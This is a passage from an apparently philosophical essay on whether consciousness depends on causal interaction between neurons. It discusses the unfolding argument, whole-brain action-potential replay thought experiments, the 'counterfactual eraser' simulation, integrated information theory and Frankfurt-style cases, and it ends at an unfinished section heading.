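Reasoning is a harder case for Pelczar. Suppose you believe that the rooster is crowing, and that if it is, the sun is about to rise. You infer that the sun is about to rise only if that third belief depends on the other two. He says that the states of the brain's surface can depend on one another in the same way. To exclude flukes, he tentatively suggests that inferring a conclusion might mean believing it in all nearby possibilities where you believe the premises, or being very likely to believe it given that you believe them. But beliefs with a common cause can meet both conditions. If a hypnotist always plants all three beliefs together, anyone who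 has the first two will have the third without inferring anything. Stand-ins that predict what the missing neurons would have done coordinate neurons in much the same way. To exclude the hypnotist, an account of inference would have to require that intervening on the first two beliefs would affect the third, which again raises the question of which inner states affect which.

Pelczar makes a weaker claim about consciousness. He thinks that, under the laws of nature, any two brains with the same perimetric properties have the same experiences, though he does not think experiences are physical properties. He supports the claim by adapting Chalmers's switching argument, with a workbook in place of the silicon visual cortex. One premise is that flipping the switch leaves the person's beliefs unchanged. That is true if beliefs are perimetric, but anyone who rejects his account of belief will want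 a separate reason to accept the premise.

### Unfolding a loop

Neuroscientists have also argued for ignoring internal structure. *The Unfolding Argument* (Doerig, Schurger and colleagues, 2019) challenges theories that say consciousness depends on how a system's parts interact. One is recurrent processing theory, which holds that visual processing becomes conscious when signals loop back from higher areas to lower ones. Another is integrated information theory, which gives a score of zero to every purely feedforward system, meaning one in which signals travel only one way.

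Any network with loops has a feedforward counterpart that gives the same outputs for the same inputs, to any accuracy required. Take a neuron M that starts silent and feeds back into itself, so that once the input x has come on, M keeps firing:

M(t+1) = M(t) OR x(t)

To unfold it, replace M with a separate copy for each step:

M₁ = x(0)

M₂ = M₁ OR x(1)

M₃ = M₂ OR x(2)

M₃ fires if the input came on at any of the three steps, as M would have by then. No signal travels backwards, but a run of a thousand steps needs a thousand copies. Doerig and colleagues point out that both recurrent and feedforward networks have already reached superhuman scores in Atari games.

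They argue that science has to rely on physical measurements grounded in people's reports. Two systems with the same input-output function will give the same reports, so an experiment can tell them apart only by looking at the brain activity itself. But we cannot assume in advance that brain activity is a sign of consciousness, because the link between the two is what we want to explain. A theory that requires loops is therefore false if it allows that the unfolded network is conscious, and if it denies this, no experiment could support the denial. *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies* (2020) attributes the problem to the fact that the process such theories require for consciousness need not accompany any particular behaviour.

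Unfolding leaves causal links in place, so if somebody forces M₁ to fire, M₂ and M₃ will fire too. The circuit of A, B and C has no loops, so under a theory that requires feedback, it would be unconscious even with every link intact. But the unfolding argument seems to extend to isolation. If a brain full of predicting stand-ins gives all the same reports, it is hard to see what evidence could show that cutting the links changed experience.

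Doerig and colleagues count direct stimulation of the brain, by electrodes or magnetic pulses, as part of the input. The original circuit and the one with the homunculus therefore have different input-output functions, because stimulating A has different effects in each. So their argument doesn't extend to the homunculus unless the homunculus also learns what the electrode is doing. The more places an experimenter can stimulate, the more of the original dependence between neurons a stand-in has to reproduce to escape detection.

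### Who else the argument hits

Defenders of integrated information theory have replied that the argument assumes functionalism. According to SelfAwarePatterns' *A response to the unfolding argument* (2020), a blogger's summary of one such reply, they accept that the two networks are alike in every way the experiments can show, but add, in effect, "except for consciousness". They also think it fair to use what we know about the inside of a human brain when comparing a person with a black box. Using that knowledge seems reasonable when the neurons are isolated. Everyone who has ever given a trustworthy report of experience had working connections between neurons, so a report from a brain without them deserves less confidence, though this isn't evidence that the person feels nothing.

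Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022) reply in *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument* that such theories make consciousness unable to affect anything measurable. If so, we could not trust reports of experience, including those on which integrated information theory bases its axioms. Their argument resembles the first Spoilar's argument against the scientists in Zuboff's story and has the same limit.

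*A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (2025) argues that functionalist and computational theories have no particular protection from the argument once it is generalised. We can swap one program for another that gives the same outputs by different internal steps, rather than swapping one physical system for another. Any theory whose predictions depend on those steps will then change its prediction while the reports stay the same. Chalmers's functionalism depends on the steps, so the argument applies to it too. The paper calls a theory "trivial" if its predictions depend strictly on what we infer from reports, and a theory on which only input and output matter comes close to that.

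Ganesh thinks that swapping one network for another doesn't count against a large class of functionalist theories. These theories consider only a system's finite-state description, so they make the same prediction for two networks that differ internally but are in the same functional state. One of his examples is a tollbooth counter that counts to eight, which can be built with or without feedback. The internal bits differ, but each state of one version corresponds to a state of the other. He is right about such theories, but Chalmers's example of the record and the dial showed that internal organisation matters very little at this level of description.

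The dispute depends partly on what counts as the same algorithm. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) says that an unfolded network can be algorithmically equivalent to the original while having a quite different intrinsic causal structure, and that recurrent processing theory could be about either the algorithm or the causal structure. On Chalmers's definition, even the algorithmic equivalence is doubtful, because the original network has one component, M, that persists through the run, while the unfolded network has three, M₁, M₂ and M₃, that each act once. This distinction matters less for isolated neurons. With predicting stand-ins, the apparatus as a whole may still run the brain's algorithm in some loose sense, but the neurons on their own preserve neither the algorithm nor the causal structure.

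### The role a state normally plays

David Lewis offers functionalists a different way to hold that the neurons still matter. As Pelczar presents his view, a state of your brain counts as a belief if states of that type normally play the role of a belief in the population you belong to, even if it doesn't play that role in you. Lewis wanted to allow for people whose brains are normal but abnormally connected to their bodies. If a surgeon rewires a sane man's nerves so that he behaves like a madman, he is still sane, because his brain states are not the ones that normally produce mad behaviour in people. Somebody completely paralysed still has beliefs for a similar reason.

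This view might seem to let an isolated neuron's firing count. Suppose that pain in humans is the firing of a certain group of neurons, because that firing normally follows injury and leads to distress and wincing. In one patient, stand-ins make the group fire, but the firing has no effects. He belongs to a population in which the firing normally has that role, so on this view he is in pain. A recording would do as well as a homunculus as the stand-in, because the role depends on what the firing does in other people's brains.

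But it is unclear which state normally has the role. In ordinary people, those neurons fire and also pass signals on to other neurons, and the signals lead to distress and wincing. The patient has the state if it is the firing alone, but not if it also includes the firing's effects on other neurons. Ordinary cases cannot settle this, because the firing and its effects always occur together, like the turning of Pelczar's rod and the spinning of the magnet. Pelczar takes the states that play these roles to be input-output properties of the brain, which a brain that follows recordings has lost.

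The view also makes a person's mind depend on other people. Pelczar imagines that a chance gathering of atoms produces a paralysed man whose brain is exactly like yours. He is the only member of his population, and none of his brain states normally causes behaviour in that population, so Lewis's theory implies that he has no beliefs. In another example, the state that works as a belief in half of a population works as a desire in the other half. No state normally plays the belief role in that population, so the theory implies that nobody in it has beliefs, even though they all go about their lives.

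Lewis's proposal could preserve a mental state but not the computation, because even if the patient's firing counts as pain, the rules that related his neurons to one another are still broken. If surgeons then isolated everyone else's neurons too, that firing would no longer normally lead to anything. The first patient would therefore stop being in pain at some point during the other operations, although nothing in his own head had changed. A defender could avoid this by counting earlier generations as part of the population, but would then have to say how long they would count.

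## Replaying a recording into every neuron of a brain

A stand-in that predicts what missing neurons would have done needs something close to a working model of the brain. Playing a recording back into a neuron is simpler, and physiologists have done it with single cells for decades. In 2022 the neuroscientists Albert Gidon, Jaan Aru and Matthew Larkum imagined doing it to every neuron in a person's brain at once, in a thought experiment that updates Zuboff's story with real laboratory techniques. They start with the working hypothesis that the firing of action potentials, the electrical pulses neurons send, causes consciousness. They then alter the participant's brain in three steps and ask the reader after each one whether to keep the hypothesis.

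The participant looks at a screen. When a green light comes on, she presses a button to report that she sees it. Meanwhile, equipment records every action potential in every neuron of her brain. The authors chose a dull task to keep emotions and free will out of the discussion, though they think a film would work just as well.

### The action potential clamp

A voltage clamp injects current to hold a cell at a "command" voltage, traditionally a simple step up or down. In an action potential clamp, the command is a previously recorded action potential. Horváth, Szentandrássy and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Coordination of Cardiac Ion Channels With Action Potential Clamp Technique*, trace the name to work on the squid axon in 1978 and describe how physiologists now use the method on heart cells. They record an action potential from a cell, feed it back as the command, and measure how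 much current the amplifier has to add. Then they block one type of ion channel with a drug and measure the extra current the amplifier supplies to replace what those channels had carried.

Gidon and colleagues model their replay on an experiment with the squid's giant synapse. In *Transmission by presynaptic spike-like depolarization in the squid giant synapse*, Llinás, Sugimori and Simon (1982) applied artificial voltage changes shaped like natural action potentials to the sending side of the synapse. The resulting transmission was "virtually indistinguishable" from natural transmission.

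A replayed pulse has the same effect on the next cell as a real one, which is a good answer to anyone who suspects it is only an imitation. But the replay fixed only the sending side and left the receiving cell free to respond. In the whole-brain version, every receiving cell is also clamped.

### From the clamp to the scattered brain

In Step 1, a clamp on each neuron's cell body forces it through its recorded sequence of voltages and overrides any other influence on its voltage. The motor neurons also fire as recorded, so the participant presses the button.

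Every synapse in the participant's brain still works, but no neuron's firing depends on any other's. For example, in the small circuit, C normally fires only if A and B have both just fired. With a clamp on each of the three neurons, C's clamp makes C fire even if A's clamp breaks and A stays silent.

In Step 2, the experimenters disconnect the synapses. They have replaced the receptors on the receiving side of each synapse with light-sensitive versions that stop passing current when light shines on the brain. This would ordinarily severely disrupt the brain's activity, but with the clamps running, every neuron fires exactly as it did in Step 1. The experimenters leave the connections to the motor neurons of the spinal cord working, so the subject presses the button again. Switching off the light reconnects the synapses.

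In Step 3, surgeons cut out the visual cortex and keep it alive, as laboratories already do for a couple of days with tissue from epilepsy operations. The experimenters play the recording into the cortex and the rest of the brain at the same time, first with the severed cortex still in place and then after moving it elsewhere. Further cuts eventually leave single neurons scattered about. In Larkum's interview on the Brain Inspired podcast, *BI 138 Matthew Larkum*, the neurons end up in Petri dishes in laboratories around the world.

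The clamps control all the firing from Step 1 onward, so neither the light nor the scalpel can change it. Gidon and colleagues therefore ask why anyone who still accepted the hypothesis after Step 1 should reject it later.

| Change to the brain | What "yes, she still sees green" implies | What "no" implies |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1: replay through clamps | Neurons need not control one another's firing | The same firing can occur with or without the experience |
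| Step 2: synapses blocked | Working synapses are unnecessary | Synapses matter to experience even when blocking them leaves the firing unchanged |
| Step 3: visual cortex cut but left in place | The brain need not be in one piece | A scalpel ends an experience that survived the loss of every synapse |
| Step 3: visual cortex moved away | A scattered brain can be conscious | Distance between neurons matters |

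The last "no" raises the odd question of whether animals with larger brains are less conscious because their neurons are further apart.

### What the amplifiers have to do

Gidon and colleagues say that in Step 1 the replay equipment causes every action potential. That fits the loss of C's dependence on A, since C would fire whatever A did. It is less clear that the equipment produces C's firing in Hall's sense.

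Horváth and colleagues point out that when the command is a cell's own action potential, the amplifier ideally adds no current, because the membrane can produce that action potential by itself. They are writing about single heart cells, but the same should hold for a neuron whose inputs repeat exactly. In Step 1, A and B fire as before and their synapses onto C still work, so C receives the same signals as the first time and its amplifier has nothing to correct. When the light blocks the synapses in Step 2, the amplifier has to supply the missing current, as it does when a drug blocks a channel in a heart cell.

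| Stage | Do signals from A and B reach C? | What sets C off, in the ideal case | C's response if A had failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded run | Yes | A and B | Stays silent |
| Step 1 | Yes | A and B | Fires |
| Step 2 | No | The amplifier | Fires |
| Step 3 | No | The amplifier | Fires |

Ideally, then, the clamp in Step 1 is a correcting stand-in, and it becomes a recorded stand-in only in Step 2. In a real brain, the amplifiers would have to keep making small corrections because, as Larkum mentions, the release of transmitter at a synapse is partly random. If nobody turned on the green light, they would also have to drive the neurons nearest the eyes from the start. C's firing in Step 1 would then have mixed causes, like the cells in Muhlestein's array under half-strength film. But the amplifiers would still have to supply far more current once the synapses were blocked, and measuring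 the currents would show this.

This makes a "no" at Step 2 more reasonable than Gidon and colleagues allow. They say that answer gives biochemical processes at the synapse a central role in consciousness even though, in their view, blocking the synapses doesn't affect how the action potentials arise. In the ideal case it does, because A and B trigger C before the block and an amplifier triggers it afterwards. Someone who thinks neurons must actually produce one another's firing can therefore say "yes" at Step 1 and "no" at Step 2 without believing anything special about synaptic chemistry.

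Many people seem to draw the line at blocking the synapses. SelfAwarePatterns' *How much can we change the causality of the brain*, a blog post about the preprint, reports a Twitter poll by the neuroscientist Anna Schapiro on a similar case. Schapiro asked respondents to imagine waving to themselves in a mirror for 30 seconds, and whether they would see themselves waving again during the replay. With clamps on every neuron, 70% thought they would. The figure fell to 28% once the synapses were blocked, 24% once the neurons were in different laboratories, and 11% if a time-zone mix-up put the firing in the wrong order. A Twitter poll is weak evidence, and it doesn't show why people answered as they did. Still, the biggest drop came when the synapses were blocked, which according to the preprint changes nothing relevant to the firing.

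### Whether "no" at Step 1 is costly

A functionalist who counts the unused lines of the table as part of the computation will say "no" at Step 1, because C now fires in all four cases instead of one, and neurons throughout the brain have changed in the same way. Gidon and colleagues think this answer is problematic because it means identical brain activity can have different outcomes.

"Identical brain activity" is ambiguous in the same way as "physical activity" in Marchal's argument. The neurons fire identically here, but 86 billion amplifiers are now in place to override them. A functionalist who says the amplifiers make a difference is rejecting the working hypothesis, but functionalists never held that firing is sufficient regardless of the circumstances.

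Gidon and colleagues also ask whether requiring cause and effect between neurons is just an ad hoc way to avoid concluding that a scattered brain is conscious. For functionalists it isn't ad hoc, because Chalmers needed the same requirement in the 1990s to explain why a rock doesn't run every program, long before anyone proposed clamping a brain.

The answer matters more to someone who hopes to explain consciousness by listing which neurons fire. In a typical experiment, researchers show people a stimulus that they notice on some trials and miss on others, then compare the brain activity. If experience ends at Step 1, even a perfect recording of every action potential would not fully explain consciousness, because it would leave open whether anybody had been conscious. This needn't worry the researchers in their daily work, since nobody has clamped their participants' brains, and the neurons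 in an ordinary brain affect one another as they fire.

The best evidence that a replay could produce experience comes from stimulating real brains. Surgeons have long known that electrodes can evoke experiences, and blind people with electrodes in their visual cortex can see shapes and even colours. *A theory of neural emulators* (2024) generalises from a circuit of two neurons, in which an experimenter replaces the incoming connections with artificial input that leaves the firing the same. It hypothesises that sufficiently precise artificial activation can bring about every neural state, including those that underlie consciousness.

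But the surgeons' electrodes drive some neurons and leave the rest of the brain free to respond. Their results show that in a connected brain, it doesn't matter how a burst of firing began. Extending this to a brain in which no neuron responds to any other requires assuming that the responses were unnecessary, which is the point in dispute. The 2024 paper adds that no experiment could reveal to the subject, from her own point of view, whether her neural states had natural or artificial causes. That is true, but if the replay left her with no experience, she would have no point of view from which to notice the loss.

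### Which theories end up with a conscious scattered brain

Gidon and colleagues use the three steps to test theories of consciousness. Their verdicts are as follows.

| Theory | What it links consciousness to | Where consciousness ends |
|---|---|---|
| Crick and Koch's theory | Firing in particular neurons | At no step |
| Recurrent processing theory | Feedback between areas of the cortex | At no step, if feedback matters only because it makes neurons fire |
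| Global neuronal workspace theory | Broadcasting information across the brain | Nothing in the theory requires it to end |
| Higher-order thought theory | Processing about the brain's own processing | Nothing in the theory requires it to end |
| Zeki's theory | Many separate "micro-consciousnesses" | At no step, and the removed cortex may be aware of green by itself |
| Dendritic integration theory | Feedback signals reaching the cell body in certain large neurons | The theory does not settle it |
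| Electromagnetic field theories | The brain's electromagnetic field | Step 3 |
| Integrated information theory | All possible cause-and-effect interactions between neurons | Step 1 |
| Searle's biological naturalism | The "right" causal powers of living tissue | Unclear, because Searle does not identify the powers |

To their credit, the authors don't exempt their own theory, dendritic integration theory. In the neurons it describes, feedback arrives at the far end of a long branch, and anaesthetics stop that end from influencing the cell body. The clamp replays firing recorded at the cell body, so that firing already includes whatever the feedback contributed. The theory leaves open whether consciousness requires the feedback to act on the cell body again during the replay, or only the resulting firing.

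The verdict on the workspace theory looks wrong if the theory is functionalist, as Gidon and colleagues say it is. They argue that a replay could reproduce the same patterns of global broadcasting. But information is broadcast only if other parts of the brain can receive it and act on it. In Step 1 no area's firing responds to any other area's, so the replay reproduces the firing that a broadcast once caused, much as a tape of a phone call reproduces both voices without connecting the callers. The blogger SelfAwarePatterns guesses that Stanislas Dehaene, one of the theory's leading defenders, would say that tampering with what makes neurons fire takes the case outside the theory.

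The same goes for higher-order theories, if being about another state requires responding to it. *A Non-equilibrium Thermodynamic Framework of Consciousness* (2020) presents functionalism and causal structure theories, such as integrated information theory, as two different frameworks. But the definition of functionalism it quotes from Chalmers is also about causal interaction between components. On that definition, the two camps disagree about networks with and without loops but agree about Step 1. Gidon, Aru and Larkum later moved closer to this view of the computation in *Does neural computation feel like something?* (2025), where they say that a replay can degrade a computation "by erasing the counterfactuals", even when it doesn't change the ongoing activity.

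Recurrent processing theory can be read in two ways. On the causal-structure reading in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, neurons in higher and lower visual areas have to constrain one another at the same time. The clamps prevent this, so on this reading the participant stops seeing green at Step 1. The theory implies that the scattered brain still sees green only if it is about the firing that feedback leads to.

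Field theories are supposed to survive Step 2, provided that blocking the synapses doesn't disturb the relevant part of the field. That is a big assumption, because much of the electrical field around neurons comes from currents at synapses. The light has stopped those currents, and the amplifiers inject current at the cell bodies instead. The field could therefore change a good deal even if every neuron fired on time.

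### Pumping blood

Gidon and colleagues also compare the brain with other organs. If someone recorded the activity of every muscle cell in a heart and replayed it in those cells, the heart would pump blood even though its cells no longer triggered one another. A replayed stomach would digest food. Searle's objection that simulating digestion on a computer won't digest a pizza doesn't apply here, because the replay happens in the original organ. Gidon and colleagues ask why consciousness should be any different.

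One answer is that pumping is an effect the heart has on blood, and each muscle cell contributes to it whatever made the cell contract. The brain has similar effects on the body, and the replay preserves them, so the participant's finger still presses the button. But a heart also speeds up when a person runs upstairs. During a replay it would keep to the recorded rhythm, so it would still pump blood but would no longer adjust the supply to the body's needs. The comparison therefore supports "yes" only if consciousness is more like pumping than adjusting, and a functionalist thinks it is more like adjusting.

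### Memory, surprise and the button

The blogger at SelfAwarePatterns argues that the participant stops being conscious at Step 2, but for a different reason from the one about amplifiers. Borrowing Daniel Dennett's question "And then what happens?", the blogger argues that being conscious of something includes connecting it with memories and being able to remember it afterwards. In Step 1 the synapses still work, so the participant might later remember seeing the light twice. Blocking them in Step 2 prevents her from forming new memories, so it would seem to her that she had blacked out.

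People forget most of their dreams, though, so not remembering an experience doesn't show there wasn't one. A memory wouldn't prove much either. One commenter on the post suggests that any changes left by a replay would be more like an implanted false memory, which the participant couldn't tell from a real one.

Another commenter thinks Step 1 would produce chaos because the brain's own activity would continue during the replay. This is a fair worry about ordinary stimulation, which adds to a neuron's existing activity, but a voltage clamp overrides that activity.

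Larkum calls himself agnostic and conflicted, but he answers "no" at Step 1, saying he would "jump off the train at the very first step". He tentatively suggests that perception depends on the brain comparing its guess about what is out there with input from the senses. An experience would then lie in the difference between the two, and when everything is a repeat, there would be no difference to experience.

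A replay does not obviously remove the difference. If the green light surprised the participant the first time, the neurons that fired in response to the surprise fire again in the replay. But her guess can no longer turn out right or wrong, and Larkum says that it must be possible for the perceiver to be wrong. His suggestion is therefore a form of the functionalist's answer, because it depends on what would have happened if the screen had shown something else.

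The experiment probably cannot settle whether consciousness needs neural activity, cause and effect between neurons, or both, although Gidon and colleagues call it a "plausible and decisive strategy" for finding out, because the recording makes the participant press the button at every step. SelfAwarePatterns points out that her reports, behaviour and brain scans would all come from the recording, and that after Step 2 she could not say later what it had been like.

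The paper suggests that visual prosthetics might provide clues. According to the paper, if experience needs neurons to affect one another, adding more electrodes to a blind person's visual cortex could at some point make their vision worse. A patient with today's electrodes might well report this, but so many stray pulses could also degrade vision for more ordinary reasons. A perfect clamp on the visual cortex would avoid that problem, but the patient, like the spectator at the basketball game, would report normal vision whether or not the experience had disappeared.

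The answer would still matter in practice. Gidon and colleagues imagine scientists replaying the neural activity of severe pain in an animal. If firing is enough for pain, the animal suffers during every replay. If neurons also have to affect one another, the replay works like an anaesthetic, and the animal's signs of agony are no more evidence of experience than the participant's button press.

### How much of a brain anyone can record and replay

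The largest electrode array that Gidon and colleagues could cite in 2022, the Argo, had 65,536 channels. To cover a human brain, each channel would have to record more than a million neurons. Optical methods have since produced recordings on a similar scale in animals. In 2025 the MICrONS project published the activity of about 75,000 neurons in the visual cortex of a mouse, and Google researchers and their collaborators released recordings of more than 70,000 neurons in a larval zebrafish. Both recordings tracked calcium, which rises when a neuron fires but changes too slowly to show every action potential, so neither would be good enough for Step 1.

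Replay is further behind because a voltage clamp needs an electrode on each cell. Larkum says making one neuron repeat its exact activity is "not even hard", and laboratories routinely record and trigger action potentials in single neurons and small networks. According to *Does neural computation feel like something?* (2025), technical limits and ethical concerns still ruled out replay in large numbers of human neurons.

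Researchers can stimulate more cells at once with light. In animals, they have triggered a memory by using light to reactivate neurons that were active during the original event. The light switches these cells on but doesn't control their voltage from moment to moment. Their synapses still work, so the rest of the brain can respond and the animal can act on the memory.

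## A device that would intervene but never does

In the first step of the 2022 replay experiment, every neuron was fitted with a clamp that ideally had nothing to correct. Gidon, Aru and Larkum return to that case in *Does neural computation feel like something?*, published in May 2025. They built a tiny artificial brain in software, recorded its neurons while it responded to a green light, and then replayed the recording into the neurons while they were already doing what the recording required. The replay didn't change the neurons' activity, but it prevented them from responding in any other way. They think this is a serious problem for computational functionalism, which seems to imply that a device can alter or end an experience by doing nothing.

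### Five neurons and two inputs

The simulated brain has five identical cortical neurons, a to e, and two input nodes that represent the lateral geniculate nucleus, which relays signals from the eyes to the visual cortex. One node drives a and the other drives b. Each cortical neuron receives signals from the three before it in a ring, so a receives them from c, d and e. To prevent runaway activity in these loops, each cortical synapse loses half its strength every time it carries an action potential, then gradually recovers.

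Green light turns on both input nodes, and all five neurons fire. Red light turns on only b's node, so b fires alone, and blue light does the same for a. Both c and d receive signals from a and b, so under green light each gets two signals, and e then gets signals from b, c and d. When b fires alone, the others get at most one signal each, which is not enough to make them fire. The whole network therefore behaves rather like neuron C in the three-neuron circuit, which needed both of its inputs.

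The paper calls this process "hue-computation" and supposes, for the sake of argument, that running it on five neurons makes the artificial subject conscious of hue. It distinguishes core computations, where changing the input-output function affects experience, from auxiliary ones, where it doesn't. Similarly, a car has one motor that moves it and another that lowers the window. Readers who think consciousness needs something else, such as a global workspace, can substitute that as the core computation.

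### Overwriting and correcting

The paper compares two kinds of replay. Feedforward replay overwrites each neuron's voltage with a recording, so the neurons no longer influence one another even though the synapses are still there. Feedback replay uses a voltage clamp, which injects current to correct a neuron only when it departs from the recording.

The injected current shows what each neuron was missing. With the green recording playing and no light on, the amplifier attached to b supplied exactly the current that b's input node had supplied during the recording. Under red light, b received its usual input, so its amplifier supplied nothing, while a's amplifier made up for the input that a lacked. Under green light, neither amplifier supplied anything.

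| Light shown while the green recording plays | Neurons that would fire without the clamp | Clamp current into a | Clamp current into b |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | Replaces the missing input | Replaces the missing input |
| Red | b | Replaces the missing input | None |
| Blue | a | None | Replaces the missing input |
| Green | All five | None | None |

All five neurons fire in every row. The blue row follows from the wiring, and the paper reports the other three. Once a and b fire on time, c, d and e should get all the input they need from their neighbours, so their amplifiers should not need to intervene in any row. Even under red light, the clamp therefore acts much like an electrode stimulating a single cell, and the other neurons still drive one another.

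### Two ways of doing nothing

Under green light, the signals from a and b set off the rest of the network just as they would without the clamp. The paper states that it relies here on a mechanistic rather than a counterfactual idea of causation. In Hall's terms, production is intact. But the network can no longer respond to red or blue light as it did before, because the amplifiers would force it back to the recording, which is why the paper calls the clamp a "counterfactual eraser".

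They distinguish two ways the amplifier can do nothing. In "Nothing type I", it is off. In "Nothing type II", it is on but injects no current, because every neuron already has the recorded voltage. The light, the firing and the causes of the firing are the same in both cases. Under their working hypothesis, the subject is conscious of green in the first case, but in the second her program has shrunk to a single path, so her consciousness should have changed or disappeared. They ask, "If the replay did nothing, how could it change consciousness?"

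This reverses Maudlin's puzzle. His machine Olympia had all the right responses to other inputs because of idle parts, whereas the clamped network lacks them because of an idle part. Some replies to Maudlin don't help here. Barnes could object that Olympia's input played no causal role, and a functionalist could add that the backup machinery played none either. But in the clamped network, the light does drive a and b, and the neurons that fire are the same ones that would have responded differently to red without the idle part.

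### How exactly the input has to repeat

The clamp does nothing only if every neuron reaches the recorded voltage unaided at every moment. That is a strict condition, because each input node in the simulation produces a random series of spikes. If the green light came on again and produced a new series, a and b would tend to fire at different times than in the recording. If one spike arrived 5 milliseconds late, the amplifier would have to supply the missing current during the delay, then cancel the surplus when the spike arrived.

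The demonstration therefore requires the same spikes at the same times in both runs. Starting the random-number generator from the same seed would ensure this, though the paper's description of its methods doesn't mention it. *Counterfactual eraser* (Gidon, 2025), the simulation's entry in a public database of neural models, describes a replay that "did not affect ongoing neural dynamics". That is true when the spike train is repeated exactly, but not necessarily when a green light is presented twice.

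The synapses must also start in the same condition. They recover with a time constant of one second, so a cortical synapse that has carried one action potential is back to about 82% of its strength after a second (1 − 0.5e⁻¹) and 99.7% after five. If the experimenters repeated the input after only one second, c and d would receive weaker signals, and their amplifiers would have to make up the difference. A programmer can restore the initial state by restarting the simulation, but nobody can restore it in a person who remembers the first green light.

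The paper suggests that the experiment could also work with five living neurons in a dish. It concedes that nobody can replay molecular noise, but says the clamp could handle the electrical effects by cancelling the new noise and reintroducing the recorded noise. As in the 2022 experiment, the amplifiers would have to keep making small corrections, so living neurons under a perfect clamp would hardly ever be in Nothing type II.

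Noise gives functionalists only a weak reason to say that the paradox doesn't apply to real brains. The experimenters could set the amplifiers to ignore departures from the recording that are no larger than noise normally produces. Red light would still trigger a correction, but a short run under green light might never trigger one. This looser clamp would erase most, but not all, of the alternatives. The experimenters could also repeat the run until noise happened to produce a match, since the puzzle requires only one run in which the device could override the neurons but never has to.

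### The clamp as part of the program

*Does neural computation feel like something?* also uses a Turing machine, whose tape contains the colour of the light, to explain what replay does to the computation. During feedforward replay, the machine follows a recorded list of writes and moves without using the tape or its table of rules. During feedback replay, it still reads the tape and applies the rules, and the replay changes the result only if that result differs from the recording.

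Suppose the table contains these two rules:

- In state 1, if the symbol is "green", write 1 and go to state 2.
- In state 1, if the symbol is "red", write 0 and go to state 3.

When the green run is replayed as feedback, a green tape takes the machine to state 2 without any correction. Under the rules, a red tape should still produce a 0 and state 3, but the replay changes these to a 1 and state 2. State 3 is still in the table, but the machine can't reach it from state 1. The paper concludes that the replay is part of the machine's new set of rules, even if the device looks external. It adds that the size of the change depends on how many of the machine's states the recorded run used.

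A functionalist can accept this, because if the clamp is part of the system, the system now runs a different program and its experience may differ too. That difference would still have a physical basis, since an amplifier that is on differs physically from one that is off. But experience would then depend on something that has no effect on any neuron during the run. Chalmers accepted a similar consequence when he replied to Bishop about deleting unused responses.

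The experimenters could also turn up the amplifiers gradually. The model neurons have a resistance of 50 megohms, or a conductance of 20 nanosiemens. For a small, steady disturbance, an amplifier that acts like an extra conductance of g nanosiemens reduces the neuron's departure from the recording to 20/(20 + g) of its original size, which is half when g is 20 and a tenth when g is 180. At a high enough setting, red light produces the green pattern. Under green light, the setting makes no difference to any neuron, but a functionalist who counts the clamp as part of the program may still have to say that the experience fades or stops as the setting rises.

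The location of the eraser matters too. The authors imagine glasses that turn every scene green, which also prevent the subject from responding to red or blue. They say the glasses do not change the computation behind the green experience, and that replaying a recording at the input nodes would work similarly, but that replaying it in the cortical neurons changes the computation. For a functionalist, moving the eraser one synapse further in may therefore eliminate the experience, even though the cortical firing could be identical in all these cases.

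### Integrated information theory

Integrated information theory also makes consciousness depend on things that never happen. It identifies consciousness with a system's power to affect itself, and uses a quantity called Φ (phi) to measure how unified that power is. The calculation uses a transition probability matrix, which gives the probability of going from each possible state to each possible next state.

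If we treat each of the five neurons as either on or off, the network has 2⁵ = 32 states, so its matrix has 32 rows and 1,024 entries. In the working network, the rows differ because the next state depends on the present one. With a perfect clamp, the recording determines the next state whatever the neurons are doing now, so every row is the same at any given step. According to the paper, Φ then falls dramatically. The theory also implies that a brain could be highly conscious while all its neurons were silent, provided they could still affect one another.

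So under integrated information theory, as under strict functionalism, "Nothing type II" can degrade consciousness, which the authors find counterintuitive in both cases. They think integrated information theory nevertheless escapes the paradox because it concerns what a system is, whereas functionalism concerns what a system does. The eraser changes what the system is without changing what it does. The theory also distinguishes a system's causal powers from "actual causation", the record of which events caused which on a particular occasion, and only the causal powers affect Φ.

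Functionalists can use much the same defence. Chalmers's whole-table definition of a program also concerns the kind of system that runs it, not what that system does on one run. If that distinction keeps integrated information theory consistent, it keeps his view consistent too. Both views still imply that an idle amplifier can affect experience.

The theories disagree about which facts matter for consciousness. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (September 2026) describes a system's functional organisation at five levels: behavioural, computational, intrinsic causal-structural, organismic, and organism-environment. Different computations can produce the same behaviour, and different causal structures can carry out the same computation. Computational functionalism treats the computational level as decisive, while integrated information theory fits most naturally at the causal-structural level.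 *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* discusses an argument by Findlay and colleagues that, according to integrated information theory, an ordinary stored-program computer could simulate another system with complete functional equivalence and still not share its experience.

But the eraser gives no reason to prefer a behavioural or causal-structural theory to a computational one. If it counts as part of the system, it changes the causal structure, the computation, and even the subject's dispositions to behave, since she would now report green when shown red. A behaviourist who defined minds by those dispositions would therefore face the same puzzle.

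### Jones and the unused device

The paper compares its eraser with a device that Harry Frankfurt imagined in 1969. Jones plans to do something immoral. Somebody has secretly put a device in his brain that will make him do it if he changes his mind. He goes ahead of his own accord, so the device never intervenes. Frankfurt concludes that Jones is morally responsible even though he could not have done otherwise, because he acted voluntarily.

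Frankfurt's device only has to secure the outcome, whether by nudging a few neurons or controlling all of them, whereas the eraser prescribes the activity of every neuron from moment to moment. The authors imagine putting the eraser in Jones's brain. If his neurons do exactly what the recording prescribes, the eraser does nothing, and Frankfurt would still blame him. A functionalist who thinks consciousness requires alternatives might have to say that Jones acted with diminished experience, or none. The authors ask whether such a functionalist could hold Jones responsible.

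The question assumes that Jones still acts voluntarily. Functionalists define deciding by its causal roles, so a functionalist who thinks the eraser destroys those roles should also deny that Jones decides anything. Frankfurt's device leaves more of his reasoning intact than the eraser does, because he can at least begin to change his mind before it intervenes.

Even so, it is hard to believe that Jones makes no decision under the eraser. He weighs the same considerations as he would without it, and each thought leads to the next in the same way. If an idle device can't stop this from being a decision, we may doubt that it can stop an experience either. The comparison doesn't settle the matter, because responsibility and experience could depend on different things, but it gives functionalists a reason to look for an account on which Jones's reasoning is intact.

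### Finks and masks

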